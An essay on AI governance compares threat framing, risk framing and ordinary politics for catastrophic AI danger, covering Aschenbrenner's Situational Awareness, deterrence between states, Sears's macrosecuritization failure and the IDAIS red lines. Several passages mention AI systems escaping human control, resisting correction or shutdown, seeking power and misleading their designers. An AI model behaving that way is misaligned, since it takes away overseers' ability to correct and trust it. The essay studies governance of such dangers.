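# Threat or risk: how the framing of catastrophic AI danger bears on restraint, secrecy and racing

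## The two framings and how they differ

Securitization (threat framing) and riskification (risk framing) are two ways of presenting a danger to a political audience. Securitization presents an issue as an existential threat, so that the audience accepts measures outside normal political rules. Riskification presents it as a set of conditions that could lead to harm, so that lasting precaution and regulation seem the right response. Scholars of international relations developed both ideas and applied them to war, terrorism, public health and climate change before applying them to artificial intelligence (AI).

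The ideas matter for AI because many researchers, officials and company leaders warn that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone to build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. People who agree about that danger can still disagree about how to describe it to governments. Treating the danger as an emergency gives a government reason to concentrate money, power and information. It may use them to stop a technology or to run a crash program, a state-backed effort to build the technology as fast as possible, often in secret, before a rival does. Treating the danger as a risk to regulate leaves more room for debate, but regulation may come too slowly or require too little. The dispute is over which framing tends to lead to restraint and which to crash programs, secrecy and racing.

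### How an issue becomes a security issue

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed the theory of securitization. The theory's central text is *Security* (1998), which Buzan and Wæver wrote with Jaap de Wilde. At the time, security scholars disagreed about the scope of their field. Traditionalists wanted to limit it to political and military affairs, while "wideners" wanted to include the economy, society and the environment. Traditionalists objected that so wide a field would be incoherent. *Security* takes the wide view but seeks coherence by defining security as a particular type of politics that can be applied to many kinds of issues.

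This politics starts with a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. An introduction to the theory on the academic website E-International Relations repeats the book's comparisons to placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship.

Suppose a defense minister tells parliament that a neighbor's new missiles will destroy the country within a year unless it lets her spend whatever she needs without a vote. The minister is the securitizing actor, and the country is the referent object, the thing she says needs protection. The missiles are the existential threat, spending without a vote is the extraordinary measure, and parliament is the audience. Her attempt to persuade parliament is a securitizing move, and she has securitized the missiles only if parliament agrees.

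The referent object need not be a state. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online explainer, gives examples by sector: sovereignty or a form of government in the political sector, an industry or a whole economy in the economic, a nation or religious community in the societal, and anything from the planet's climate to one local species in the environmental. The extraordinary measures vary as widely, though the justification is always that normal procedures cannot meet the danger.

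*Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such measures with education policy, which governments make through ordinary legislation. Political executives and security agencies handle a securitized issue through special and more opaque procedures, and they may redirect resources or mobilize force. Most scholars in this tradition regard securitization as undesirable because it moves power toward a few actors and away from democratic procedure.

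The original model of how this happens is narrow. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, objected that it covers only the speech of dominant actors, and only the moment at which they intervene. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, review later research that added practices and tools. Officials can turn an issue into a security matter through routine, without any dramatic speech. A government that puts an intelligence agency in charge of supervising AI laboratories may have securitized AI even if no minister ever called it a threat to survival.

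An issue can be securitized whether or not the danger is real. Another introduction on E-International Relations explains that an issue becomes a security issue because an actor has labeled it one, not because it objectively threatens anyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, read a successful securitization as showing that the portrayal was persuasive. A greater danger can also get less attention as a security issue than a lesser one. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, points out that climate change is a more fundamental threat to life than terrorism, yet terrorism held a prominent place on the security agenda of Western states in the early twenty-first century.

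Securitization theory therefore cannot settle whether advanced AI endangers people, which is a question for technical evidence. Someone may think a loss of control quite likely and still oppose securitizing it because they fear what governments would do with the powers. A contractor who thinks it very unlikely may still welcome securitization because it brings funding.

### Risk as a separate kind of speech act

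In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) argued that risk politics is a distinct kind of speech act, with its own advantages and dangers, and used climate change to demonstrate this. He disagreed with several writers who had argued that risk was becoming the new security. In their view, governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at dangers that were merely potential or hypothetical, and less than existential. Talk of risk would then be securitization with a lower threshold.

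His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. A threat is a direct cause of harm. A risk, in his sense, is a constitutive cause, a condition that makes the harm possible. When a storm surge floods a town, the surge is the direct cause. The constitutive causes are the houses on low ground, the neglected dike and the missing evacuation plan. The town can try to hold back the surge, which comes from outside and is beyond its control. Its own street plan is a condition it can change, rather than something it can defend itself against.

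Securitization leads to a plan to defend the referent object against something external, while riskification leads to a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm," in the words of Corry that Morsut and Engen quote. The second kind of plan uses permanent programs to make the referent object itself less vulnerable and to improve the capacity to govern it. Corry calls this "second-order" security. It continues indefinitely because there is no enemy to defeat and the conditions need constant attention.

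The two framings also treat time and uncertainty differently. In Morsut and Engen's summary, a threat has a clear source and a time frame, and is concrete enough for particular people to act on at once. A risk may come from many sources at an uncertain date, and people cannot respond to it directly. People who think in terms of risk therefore use scenarios, probabilities, prevention and preparedness, while people who think in terms of threat use defense and deterrence. The precautionary principle, which permits protective steps before harm is fully proven, legitimizes the measures taken against risks.

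Measures taken under risk logic can still be severe. Morsut and Engen cite the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, arguing that the interventions were serious but transparent and that the public saw them as legitimate. The example is questionable, since many governments imposed lockdowns hurriedly under emergency powers, which looks much more like securitization. But it does show that severity alone cannot distinguish the two framings, because a regulator can impose something drastic as a precaution and a minister can declare an emergency and then do very little.

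Vocabulary doesn't distinguish the two framings either. Writers on AI safety often speak of "existential risk," meaning a chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. A speaker who uses that phrase to demand immediate and exceptional action is making a securitizing move in the Copenhagen School's sense, even though the phrase contains the word "risk." In risk analysis, the word usually means an uncertain consequence that someone can study and perhaps measure. Corry's concept concerns the political act of treating an issue as a risk, so, like securitization theory, it doesn't address how large the danger is.

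He also says little about who performs that act. Morsut and Engen infer that the riskifying actors are people with authority over plans and precautionary policies, whose judgments draw on scientific communities and their assumptions. Such people seldom need to make a dramatic public appeal. Barquet and colleagues say riskification may proceed through technocratic politics, far from public attention, and they find it "no less normatively worrisome" than securitization. They argue that if danger is everywhere and permanent, the measures against it may spread across society and weaken democratic control without anyone declaring an emergency.

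### Ordinary politics as the third possibility

A government can leave an issue to ordinary politics, where it gets no special security priority and people debate it openly and weigh it against other things they want. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) examines whether climate adaptation in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had become a security issue and, if so, of which type. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted its framework for AI, and the table follows their version.

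| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grammar** | A scenario of direct harm: an existential threat to a valued referent object | Conditions that could lead to harm: a risk to an object that people can govern | An issue that people can measure, adapt and modify |
| **Political imperative** | Defend the referent object against an external threat | Govern the object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
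| **Effect** | Justifies exceptional measures in the name of survival, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precaution, including safety margins | Justifies trade-offs with other goods |

The second and third columns are the harder pair to tell apart, because both kinds of politics use laws, agencies and budgets. They differ in whether safety has a protected margin. Engineers build a bridge to carry far more than the traffic they expect, and no one reconsiders that margin each time steel becomes expensive. Risk framing means keeping a similar margin. In ordinary politics safety has no such protection, and a majority may decide that a little more danger is worth accepting for cheaper electricity or faster growth.

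Rhinard and colleagues found that risk-oriented securitization can be hard to distinguish from ordinary politics in the three countries they studied, where it was called "business as usual." A 2024 US State Department statement on AI is a clearer case of ordinary politics. It mentioned no threatening adversary, no military purpose and no object in need of protection. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined twenty-five texts by government bodies, technical organizations and news media, and the statement was one of two that fitted ordinary politics best.

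### From the nation to humanity

The same grammar can be used whoever's survival is at stake. In national securitization, the referent object is the nation and the threat is usually a rival state. But speakers may also claim to defend something much larger. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for these cases, in which many smaller securitizations are grouped under one global threat. The standard example is the Cold War, when governments treated local wars, spy scandals and even trade disputes as parts of a single struggle between two blocs.

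The Cold War also shows that a macrosecuritization need not unite everyone, since each bloc named the other as the threat. In humanity securitization, the referent object is all of humanity. States may still fail to respond sufficiently to a credible warning of this kind, an outcome the political scientist Nathan Sears called macrosecuritization failure.

National and humanity securitization already exist side by side for AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that technical and scientific organizations in the United States mostly described AI as a danger to humanity that needs a coordinated global response. Government texts were more divided, and some named a specific adversary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect friction between the two framings, because competition between states can undermine the cooperation that a danger to everyone would require.

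### One danger under four descriptions

Suppose a company trains an AI system that can plan and act for long periods without help. The system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they can neither correct it nor shut it down. Four speakers could describe this same loss of control to a government in the following ways.

A national security official might present catastrophic AI danger as a national threat. In this account, a rival state is close to building an AI system that it will either lose control of or use to dominate everyone else, and the nation may not survive either outcome. This framing encourages secrecy around research, background checks and guards at laboratories, export controls on chips, and perhaps sabotage of the rival's project. It may also encourage a crash program, on the reasoning that the nation is safest if its own engineers build the system first. The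 concern is then less about a machine that nobody can control and largely about a machine in the wrong hands.

A group of scientists might call the same system a threat to humanity. They would argue that an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, whoever built it, so the people of the rival state need protection too. This framing still leads to exceptional measures, such as an immediate halt to training above a certain size, inspection of data centers across borders, emergency powers to close a facility, and conceivably force against a state that refuses. But the reason to build the system first is much weaker, because an uncontrolled system at home is as dangerous as one abroad.

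A regulator who speaks of risk would begin with how control could fail. Tests may miss dangerous behavior, companies may rush releases, and staff may give a system wide access to computers because supervision is slow and expensive. She would propose licenses for the largest training runs, outside evaluation before release, duties to report incidents, rehearsed shutdown procedures, and a rule that developers stop well before their tests stop being informative. This work has no end date, and its success is hard to notice because it consists of accidents that do not happen.

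A legislator might treat catastrophic AI danger as an ordinary policy issue, with loss of control as one possible harm among several, to be weighed against possible benefits such as better medicines and higher wages. The legislator's committee would hear from companies, unions and researchers, and might fund some research and make developers liable for damage. A later committee could reverse both decisions. This approach leaves the most room for disagreement and correction, but it gives no special weight to an outcome from which there would be no recovery.

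How people describe the danger is only loosely tied to the measures they support. Both the scientists and the regulator could support a halt to training, for example. The scientists would want it as an emergency order, while the regulator would write it into a license as a safety margin, with published conditions for lifting it. Even a legislator could vote for it if the public cared enough. Each description makes some requests easy to justify and leaves others needing more explanation, and the audience decides whether to accept them.

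### Whether the two logics can be kept apart

Political speakers mix the two framings in practice, and critics have objected to Corry on this ground. *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (Odeyemi, 2021) reports two common criticisms. One is that the logics of threat and risk intersect, so describing climate change as a risk should not replace describing it as a threat. The other is that riskification may be counterproductive. The paper still defends the concept, and finds that speakers in the United Nations Security Council have riskified climate change.

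The records of international organizations support the critics' point that the two framings mix, and show that a single organization can hold both and pass either on to another. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, coded 219 United Nations and 169 European Union documents from 1972 to 2023. The United Nations first took a risk-oriented approach to climate adaptation, and the European Union later adopted similar language and methods, but the European Union also occasionally brought threat framing back into the United Nations.

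Some AI policy texts also mix the two framings. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly uses the language of risk. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' coding, "risk" and "regulation" were the leading categories, at about 42 and 20 percent. Yet the order also names national security as something to protect and treats AI as a special case among technologies. In security agencies, this mixture may be normal. In *Riskification and the production of threat*, Aanonsen and Knudsen compare an American system for detecting computer intrusions with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism program, and describe calculating and governing risk as the default in both fields. Using risk methods evidently does not remove an issue from security officials' control.

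In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found that the apocalyptic images common in climate politics rarely led to exceptional measures and instead led to risk management. They conclude that the logics of catastrophe and risk management need each other, because talk of catastrophe legitimises the daily administration of risk. If that holds generally, warning of extinction by AI may lead to something like a reporting requirement, and the fear that such language must produce emergency government is exaggerated. But the finding may not carry over from climate change, where the danger is slow and no single party causes it, to a technology that a rival state could be building.

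Corry's reasons for separating the two logics hold even when the logics are mixed in practice. If every precaution against a possible harm counts as securitization, the word loses the precision that made the Copenhagen School's theory useful, and analysts can no longer tell a flood plan from a state of emergency. Separating the logics also lets analysts understand risk politics on its own terms and helps clarify the logic of ordinary politics. Methmann and Rothe tend to argue in the other direction, but their result supports the separation, because they could find that apocalyptic speech ended in risk management only by telling the two apart.

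Barquet and colleagues take a middle position, placing ordinary policymaking at one end of a scale, classical securitization at the other, and degrees of riskification between them. This fits the mixed documents better than three separate categories would. But it makes riskification a weaker form of securitization, which is close to the view Corry set out to refute.

In the AI texts, the distinction seems to reflect a real difference in language, even where the framings mix. Across Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' twenty-five texts, the code for risk appeared with the code for regulation 66 times, while the code for threat did so 7 times. Risk was the more common code, with 1,135 occurrences against 383, but it still appeared with regulation about three times as often in proportion to its total. Mentions of an adversary appeared with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. This evidence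 is modest, because the researchers derived their first list of codes from the theory, and words appearing together in a document do not show what a government did afterwards.

Morsut and Rhinard use three indicators to tell the framings apart: a text's language, the people it puts in charge, and the tools it gives them. Dramatic images, senior political or military authority and military instruments point to threat framing, while language about vulnerability, control by technical experts and the use of assessment models point to risk framing. A speech that warns of human extinction but leads to a licensing office staffed by engineers is therefore risk framing on two of the three indicators.

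## The case for treating advanced AI as a national security emergency

The best-known argument for treating advanced AI as a national threat is *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series. Aschenbrenner had worked at the AI company OpenAI on controlling systems more capable than people. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a state program to be the first to build AI more capable than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also treats the technology as a national security matter, but proposes that states deter one another from racing for it.

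Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI systems could do AI research and speed it up enormously. He calls the period between the two an intelligence explosion.

He calls his position "AGI realism." In the closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he gives it three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up." He contrasts his position with those of "doomers," who want to pause AI indefinitely, and enthusiasts, who deny there is much danger.

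### A decisive weapon and a determined rival

The argument begins with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands, a result he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors might find a rival's submarines and swarms of tiny drones might disable its launchers.

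Critics of AGI realism answer that better technology often fails to win wars. The United States left Afghanistan to the Taliban despite an enormous technical advantage, because it was willing to make only a limited commitment to the war. The example has limited force against Aschenbrenner, who worries about one great power overwhelming another in a conflict where both would commit nearly everything. But it suggests that such a conflict is a narrow basis for a whole AI policy.

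Aschenbrenner argues that China can compete. In 2024 it could make chips of the same generation as the A100 processor from Nvidia, the leading American designer, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. Over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expects China to steal whatever algorithms it lacks.

He considers a safety treaty "fanciful." Governments that feared AGI would also believe that a few months' lag could become permanent, so each would be tempted to cheat. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, enough to retaliate even if the other side ran a secret crash program. He argues that a secret AI program, however, might win a decisive advantage. This objection is more serious than general distrust of China because it would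 apply to any two states that shared these beliefs about AI.

### Why the state, and why in secret

Aschenbrenner makes his case for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the result of the money and work that went into the model. He estimates that stealing the research methods behind the model could also be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He thinks only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, while thousands across the industry had access to the most important secrets when he wrote.

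He proposes data centers with no outside network connection and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He doubts that companies could do this alone and reports a security expert's estimate that, even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the model weights if it made that its top priority. A government can vet staff more thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison and use what its intelligence agencies know about foreign spying.

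Aschenbrenner accepts that secrecy would slow American research. He argues that a 10 percent slowdown could badly hurt one company against its competitors, but if every company accepted it, the country would keep a lead it would otherwise lose to theft. He also sees security as a safety measure, because it keeps dangerous models from terrorists and lets developers test an untrustworthy system in isolation. This safety argument doesn't depend on racing, since a government that stopped all further training would still want to protect existing model weights from theft.

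In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts courts, constitutions and military norms more than the special governance structures of AI companies. He also expects regulation to be too slow for an intelligence explosion, which he compares to fighting a war. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will merge their efforts under government direction, more or less voluntarily, while Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies could remain private, as defense contractors do. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was hidden even from Congress, so he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

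The need for American chips complicates this plan. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also describes China as an aggressive adversary, but notes that most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan and that moving supply chains to the United States would take years. A project built from existing components might bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into its data centers. The government would have to either accept that danger or wait for trusted hardware.

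### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead for safety as well as for power, and on safety he argues for restraint. In a close race, he expects both sides to abandon caution for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first. He thinks a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin, while a two-year lead would let it delay for six months at a critical point or use much of its computing power for research on keeping systems under control.

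Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

This plan therefore puts secrecy and speed first, with restraint to follow only if the leading government chooses it. That choice could be hard. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see warning signs in their own systems and want to delay the next training run by three months, but then hear from intelligence agencies that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a chain of command that can make such decisions, but gives no rule for making them. A rival that expected to lose might also attack before it had to bargain, and he concedes that at first the incentives to strike would be "tremendous."

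The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls for speed but not for restraint later. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating," which gives orders for them priority over others. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

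The recommendation includes no safety condition, no point at which the program should slow down, and no offer to China. The version that went to Congress omits the safety margin that Aschenbrenner gives as a main reason for wanting a lead.

### Deterrence instead of a crash program

Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and recommend viewing AI in those terms. They name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as the threats. But they think a state that sought dominance would threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control of its system, and would endanger everyone, itself included, if it lost control.

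*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that if a state tried to gain a monopoly on advanced AI, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with covert operations that degrade a rival's training runs and go as far as physical attacks on its data centers. The paper argues that the AI superpowers are already in this standoff because data centers are fairly easy to sabotage. States that recognized this would have less reason to try for a monopoly.

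MAIM needs a different kind of secrecy from the one Aschenbrenner wants, because each state has to see enough of its rivals' projects to know when one is becoming dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want transparency into data centers and clearly communicated steps of escalation. They also want data centers to be far from cities in case the centers are attacked. They would still guard model weights and track chips to keep both from terrorists.

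Deterrence would restrain both sides, but by threatening violence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race would speed them up, though deterrence is unlikely to halt progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only credible threat left would be ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a problem for anyone who wants both a fortified national project and MAIM, because the fortifications would remove the less violent ways of stopping the project.

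Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep competing, including by making AI chips domestically and adopting AI-enabled weapons. But their strategy shows that someone can see AI as a national security threat and still reject a crash program, if they expect rivals to respond to the program with force.

### The reply that the framing helps create the race

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive." He thinks the government project will come whether or not anyone wants it. He compares the likely change of mood to March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress approved emergency spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP.

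Gideon Futerman, who applies securitization theory to the essays, replies that they are themselves a securitizing move and help bring about the race they claim to describe. Once officials accept that a rival's AI threatens national survival, he argues, they will race even if no competitor is close, and they will see safety evaluations and other slow precautions as distractions from the need for supremacy.

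Futerman's strongest point is that the government would have to treat AI as an emergency to gain a lead, then give up that outlook to use the lead for safety. He doubts that security institutions change course so easily. He also finds Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a pause circular, because Aschenbrenner rejects a pause on the ground that America must lead, and argues that America must lead partly by assuming that a pause is unworkable.

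Futerman also argues that if only a state emergency could release the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expects AGI to cost, then AGI would arrive much later without one. Everyone would then give up less by agreeing not to build it. But Aschenbrenner expected AI revenues to grow fast enough for companies to build clusters costing over $100 billion, so private investment might fund much of the development without an emergency.

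Futerman supports his reading by counting terms in *Situational Awareness*. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. "Existential" appears 7 times, and by his reading 3 of those uses refer to an "existential race" with China and only 1 clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity.

The passages only partly support Futerman's reading. All three mentions of an existential race are in *Lock Down the Labs*, and two of them come with warnings about lost time for safety or about self-destruction. China causes the race in these passages, but the race is existential partly because the winner may lose control too. Another use of "existential" describes AGI as a challenge to the national security of the United States, which fits his reading well, and one describes COVID-19. Even the use that clearly concerns humanity is about new means of mass death and doesn't mention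 a system that escapes control. The count of "humanity" also leaves out "mankind," which appears three times in *V. Parting Thoughts* alone, once in a sentence about mutual annihilation.

A count like this can show which vocabulary dominates, but not what the author wants to protect or what officials did after reading the essay. An essay about spies and chip factories will mention national security often, whatever its purpose. Futerman has better evidence in Aschenbrenner's statement that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win," and in the policies that follow from it. Futerman grants that Aschenbrenner wants to defend the free world and probably believes that this protects everyone. But Futerman thinks such causes tend to work like national ones in practice, as they did in the Cold War.

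Futerman accepts some security measures, such as restricting the spread of model weights and improving cybersecurity, which he thinks governments could pursue through ordinary politics. Other critics of AGI realism would treat particular dangers as security matters, such as the open release of hazardous models or the use of AI in weapons systems, but not all AI progress. They also warn that an American bid for dominance could push China to build faster and less carefully.

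### Whether the rivalry would exist anyway

Defenders of the emergency framing can answer that states would compete however people described the danger of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states look after their own strength because no authority stands above them, and that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance. The United States had restricted chip exports to China before Aschenbrenner wrote. Both countries would want powerful AI for its military and commercial rewards even if nobody described either one as a threat to the other's survival.

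This answer is convincing about rivalry in general but less so about a race to superintelligence. Two governments can compete over chips for years without either starting a crash program. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government was probably not yet fully convinced of AGI's importance, and he called this the "saving grace" for American security. A public American program to acquire AGI first would give Beijing a strong reason to become convinced. Aschenbrenner would reply that rising revenues and visible leaps in capability would have the same effect. The disagreement is then about how much official language adds to the effect of revenues and capabilities, which neither he nor Futerman measures.

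*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether the nuclear comparison fits. It argues that most military technologies are unlike the atomic bomb, and asks which difficult step the United States could prevent China from reproducing. The software that helps a model work through long tasks is a poor candidate, because a few engineers at a startup built an effective version in a few months. If an AGI program's main advantage came from steps this easy to copy, even the strictest secrecy would do little to protect it.

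### The proposals since 2024

The Commission was still promoting its proposal for an AGI program in February 2025, when two commissioners discussed it in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the ten priorities in the Commission's next annual report included a new agency for export controls and sanctions, a rule that would let Chinese users rent advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them, and a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. None of the public recommendations was for an AGI program, but one recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, was in a classified annex. The Commission may therefore have dropped its proposal or moved it to the classified annex.

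The Commission still focuses on the rivalry with China. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports its 2026 finding that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that China still has much less computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions. These findings support keeping chips from a rival, and the United States can do that without building AGI first.

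The dates Aschenbrenner gave for some of his predictions have also passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on a personal blog, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy held up better than his political ones. Commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he expected, and research on deceptive behavior by AI systems weakened the case for his optimism about safety. The deals and looser controls count against his claim that governments will inevitably respond as he describes, although the period he gave for the Project runs to 2028.

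## The case for treating advanced AI as a threat to all humanity

Aschenbrenner and the Commission want emergency measures so that the United States can build advanced AI first. Others who warn of catastrophe want emergency measures to stop or slow its development. For them, the referent object is humanity and the threat is the technology itself, whoever owns it. Nathan Sears developed a theory of why such warnings fail, which Futerman used to criticize Aschenbrenner.

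### Existential security

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a security policy centered on the survival of humankind. It would cover human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilization or, at worst, human extinction. The dangers he studied included nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI systems whose aims conflict with people's.

Sears found the existing frameworks inadequate because national security protects the state, while human security, an idea from development policy, protects individuals from harms such as hunger and violence. He thought national security could even increase the danger to humanity, because it usually relies on military force and the balance of power. A state that builds more nuclear weapons to deter a rival may be safer from invasion, but a war would then be worse for everyone, including its own citizens. Sears preferred methods such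 as mutual restraint and resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from a disaster.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security to the study of existential risk, where earlier writers had mostly treated security as self-evidently good. Sears took the Copenhagen School's grammar of security and replaced the nation with humanity. Hobson and Corry question his assumption that the logic of security stays the same after this change.

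### Why warnings to humanity fail

Sears also wrote a doctoral thesis explaining why states so often fail to act on dangers of this size. He defended it in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), but other writers often cite it as 2023.

He defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states fail to respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

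There is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and enforce emergency measures. Scientists can warn, but they cannot close a laboratory, and a small state cannot inspect a large state's data centers against its will. The great powers are therefore the most important audience. In a related paper, Sears classed a state as a great power if its own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. Of the eight leading states he examined, only China, Russia and the United States met that test.

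These states need to agree because restraint is risky for any one of them alone. If the United States halted a dangerous project while China continued, American officials would still face the original danger and a stronger rival. Chinese officials would have the same worry about the United States.

Within each government, treating AI as a threat to all humanity (humanity securitization) competes with treating it as a matter of national security (national securitization). Both claim the highest priority, but the first calls for shared limits, which require inspection and some openness, while the second calls for a national lead, which requires secrecy and speed. Sears argued that the first approach, or macrosecuritization, fails when leaders fear a rival state more than the threat to everyone. Leaders may accept that a technology could end civilization and still conclude that their own country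 should control it.

Sears named three conditions that influence which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, the power and interests of the domestic groups promoting each account, and leaders' beliefs about threats. The first two look unfavorable to treating AI as a threat to all humanity, since the United States and China are rivals and both have companies and military agencies that gain from developing AI. Leaders' beliefs may be easier to change, and scientists' public warnings are mostly attempts to change them.

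His evidence came mainly from studies of atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970 and AI since 2014. But his definition makes the theory harder to test, because it combines whether the audience accepts a warning with whether the response is adequate. If the great powers accepted a warning about AI, declared an emergency and chose useless measures, the case would count as a failure even though the audience was persuaded. Ordinary regulation might also remove a danger after the emergency claim had convinced no one. To show that national securitization causes failure, a researcher has to measure the framing and the result separately.

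Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) give a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers in a system of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as lasting conditions. If so, even leaders who agreed about the danger might never treat it as urgent, and better relations between Washington and Beijing would help less than Sears's theory implies.

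Later work on existential security takes more account of national interests. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the approach will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. In nuclear politics, he wants states to seek security jointly with their adversaries instead of against them. This is more realistic than asking a government to put humanity before its own people. But it keeps national security agencies involved, and they could use the same language to justify a national program.

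### What the scientists have asked for

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published the best-known warning in 2023. Its single sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers.

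The sentence names no enemy state, and the referent object is humanity, since extinction would affect everyone. But it uses the words "risk" and "priority," and includes no particular measure. The center wanted to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts shared the concern. The sentence is an incomplete securitizing move because it contains a claim about survival but no demand for exceptional action.

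The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese, Western and other experts, have produced more detailed proposals. Bengio and Stuart Russell started the series with two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first meeting, held near Oxford in October 2023, aimed to help prevent worst-case outcomes, including human extinction, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The participants called for coordinated global action against "unacceptable risks to humanity."

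In Beijing in March 2024, the group compared the danger to nuclear war and recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated to avert catastrophe during the Cold War. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
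- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Governments would register large training runs, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. That last proposal limits sovereignty in practice, because it penalizes states that keep their own weaker rules.

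IDAIS went further at its Venice meeting in September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for an eventual international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. In the meantime, national authorities would agree on incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires," warning signs that trigger a response. The signatories also asked states to keep safety research separate from their wider competition over AI, so that rivals could cooperate on safety while still competing.

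At the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants argued that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for red lines that states could verify and an international body to coordinate standards, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

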